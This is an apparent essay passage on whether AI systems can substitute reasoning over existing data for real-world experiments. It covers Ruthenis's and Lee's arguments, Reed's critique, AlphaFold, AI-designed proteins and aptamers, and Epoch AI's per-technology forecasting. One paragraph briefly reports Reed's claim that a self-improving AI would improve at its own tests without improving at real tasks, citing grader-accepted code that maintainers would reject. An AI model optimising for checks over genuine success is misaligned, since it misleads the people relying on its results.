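Thane Ruthenis defends reasoning from existing data in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*. Ruthenis argues that practice is useful only because it reveals how an environment works, so an agent that already knows this has nothing to learn from practice. For example, someone who has just heard the rules of noughts and crosses can see, without playing a game, that the centre square is a good opening move.

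Readers objected that people need experience to find out how the environment works. Ruthenis answered that this knowledge can come from other sources. Someone could learn enough to build a working rocket from small experiments that don't involve rockets, although in practice this would usually take more resources than testing prototypes.

Another reader gave the example of a worn pinball table. No mind could play it expertly from a photograph, because the ball's path depends on dents and weak bumpers that the photograph doesn't show, and chaos magnifies any error. But someone could scan the surface and fire a few balls at the bumpers instead of playing thousands of games. Good reasoning can replace most of the practice with a few well-chosen measurements. This seems to me the right compromise, and neither side is far from it.

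However, choosing the measurements requires some idea of what could go wrong. Timothy Lee makes this point in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* (Understanding AI), partly in reply to a reader who argued that the world resembles chess because it follows simple physical rules. A simulated rocket has to leave out most of the detail of a real one, and deciding what to leave out requires knowing how rockets fail. Engineers who haven't thought of fuel sloshing in the tank will leave it out of both the simulator and the design. The fusion forecasters in Livermore could miss a flaw in the same way, because they could explain a low yield only by the flaws they had included in their model.

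People are harder to simulate than rockets. By 2021, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. The simulated miles were useful because Waymo could check and correct the simulator against the real ones. Lee contrasts this with a government that uses AI to plan an invasion. The government can't stage practice invasions or deduce from first principles how many troops the other side has, what secret weapons it holds or how long its morale will last.

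A simulation needn't be accurate in every respect to be useful, as Lee acknowledges. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a Rubik's Cube, and the hand could then turn a real one. A planner may also find a strategy that works for any plausible number of troops. But if the best choice depends on a fact missing from its data, even a more intelligent planner has to send someone to find out.

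*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) extends this argument to all AI progress. AI systems have become good at programming partly because programmers left behind a vast record of their work. For most other jobs, the written record contains descriptions and advice, which are a poor substitute for practice. Reed argues that better learning methods won't solve this, because an AI can't learn from data that nobody has recorded. Some of the data can't exist yet. Customers reveal what they want by choosing among real products, so no simulator can contain their reactions to a product that nobody has offered them yet.

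An AI that improves itself inside a data centre would therefore get better at its own tests without necessarily getting better at the real tasks. Reed gives an example from programming, where on one benchmark human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepts. This obstacle would remain even if AI companies had all the chips they wanted for experiments.

An AI might get around the problem by developing a very good general method of learning in the data centre, then learning quickly once outside. Reed doubts that it could tell which method was best without trying them on a wide range of real problems. But it could do some of this testing on old data, by hiding part of a record and checking how well each method predicts the hidden part. The scientists in *That Alien Message* do something similar when they show new students only the first 32 rows of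 a grid and test their theories on the other 224. This works only where somebody has already recorded relevant data, so it answers Reed's objection better for physics and biology than for new products or negotiations.

Reed's argument is also weaker for molecules than for markets. People's preferences can change or form when they encounter something new, whereas physics already determines how a protein folds, whether or not anyone has studied it. An AI designing molecular machines needs facts that are hard to obtain, but those facts don't depend on the choices of millions of people.

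### Proteins as a test case

Protein folding is the best available test of how well existing data can replace new experiments. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted proteins' shapes from their amino-acid sequences in a contest that compared predictions with measured structures the entrants hadn't seen. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand for every structure that laboratories had measured.

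Those predictions depended on past experiments, though they needed no new ones. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, where scientists have been depositing their measurements since 1971. AlphaFold also used the sequences of related proteins from many species. Positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein.

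Ruthenis argues that the existing protein structures must already have contained enough information to predict the others, and that people had been unable to extract it. The successful predictions support Yudkowsky's view of how much data people waste, but they did not come from solving the equations of quantum mechanics for each protein. It is also less clear whether the result carries over to molecular machines, because nobody has 170,000 measured examples of those.

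Designing a new protein is closer to designing a machine. In 1981, Drexler proposed protein design as the path to molecular manufacturing, according to *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*. AI systems now design proteins to stick to a chosen target, a common first step towards a drug, and laboratories then test whether the proteins stick.

*ProteoCraft* (2026) reports tests of designs for two targets on the surface of human cells: PD-L1, which some tumours use to switch off immune cells, and IFNAR2, part of the receptor for the signalling protein interferon. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that design aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that fold up and bind to a target. The agents used the laboratory results from each round to improve the next. The last column of the table shows how many designs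 a laboratory would have to test for a 95% chance of at least one success, if each had the same independent chance h of working. This is the smallest n for which (1 − h)ⁿ is at most 0.05.

| Designs | Successes | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Small proteins for PD-L1 | 29 of 35 (83%) | 2 |
| Small antibodies for IFNAR2 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 6 |
| Aptamers for myoglobin, round 1 | 20 of 196 (10%) | 28 |
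| Aptamers for myoglobin, round 2 | 9 of 244 (4%) | 80 |
| Aptamers for myoglobin, round 3 | 184 of 549 (34%) | 8 |

The PD-L1 result is close to success on the first try, and the team achieved it without using laboratory results to improve the designs. But PD-L1 is a favourable case because it is a well-studied target. The IFNAR2 figure counts only the nine designs that the laboratory could produce in sufficient quantity, and with so few, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%.

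The aptamers show what testing can add. The success rate fell in the second round, when the researchers began to exclude strands that stuck to the testing material instead of to myoglobin, a protein found in muscle, so some of the first round's successes may have been false. The rate then rose ninefold once the agents could learn from these results. A program that predicts how the strands fold couldn't have replaced the tests, because it contains no information about the target.

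Researchers also use computer models to check designs before making them. *ProtDBench* (2026) compared several commonly used models against a large set of laboratory results and found that the models had substantial biases and limited agreement with each other. A design that passes one model's check may fail another's, so a laboratory that skipped the final experimental test would be relying heavily on its choice of model.

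A protein that binds to its target must also reach the right tissue, treat the disease and avoid harming the patient to work as a drug. Historically, about nine in ten drugs that entered clinical trials failed. Better binding designs reduce the number of early tests, but they don't show how a whole human body will respond.

### Estimating one technology at a time

The proteins and aptamers needed very different amounts of testing, so a single answer for all technologies would be of little use. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), the research institute Epoch AI proposes answering the question for one technology at a time. It argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but very little about how hard it would be to develop particular technologies.

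Under the proposal, the forecaster first chooses a technology and defines it concretely, for example as a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and send the copies onwards. The forecaster then specifies the AI, including how many systems there are, how fast they think and what physical equipment they control. Finally, the forecaster estimates how long those systems would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

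Epoch AI knows of only one public attempt to do all of this. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. People have made similar engineering forecasts without AI. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first got to space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years ahead. Epoch AI admits it picked these examples because they came true, and that a full list of such forecasts might look much worse.

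Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would think of. Epoch AI suggests first considering a billion AI systems that match top human experts. If they could build molecular machines within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, a superintelligence might still succeed, but the analysis would show which obstacles it would have to overcome.

For molecular machines, much would depend on how many rounds of tests must be done in sequence. Suppose human researchers would need 200 rounds, each with two weeks of thinking and one week in the laboratory, for a total of 600 weeks, or about eleven and a half years. Instant thinking would reduce that to 200 weeks, or just under four years. If better designs also cut the number of rounds to 50, and automated laboratories cut each test to two days, the project would take 100 days. These numbers are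 invented, but a chemist could assess whether 50 rounds would be enough, and an engineer could assess whether a laboratory could finish each one in two days.
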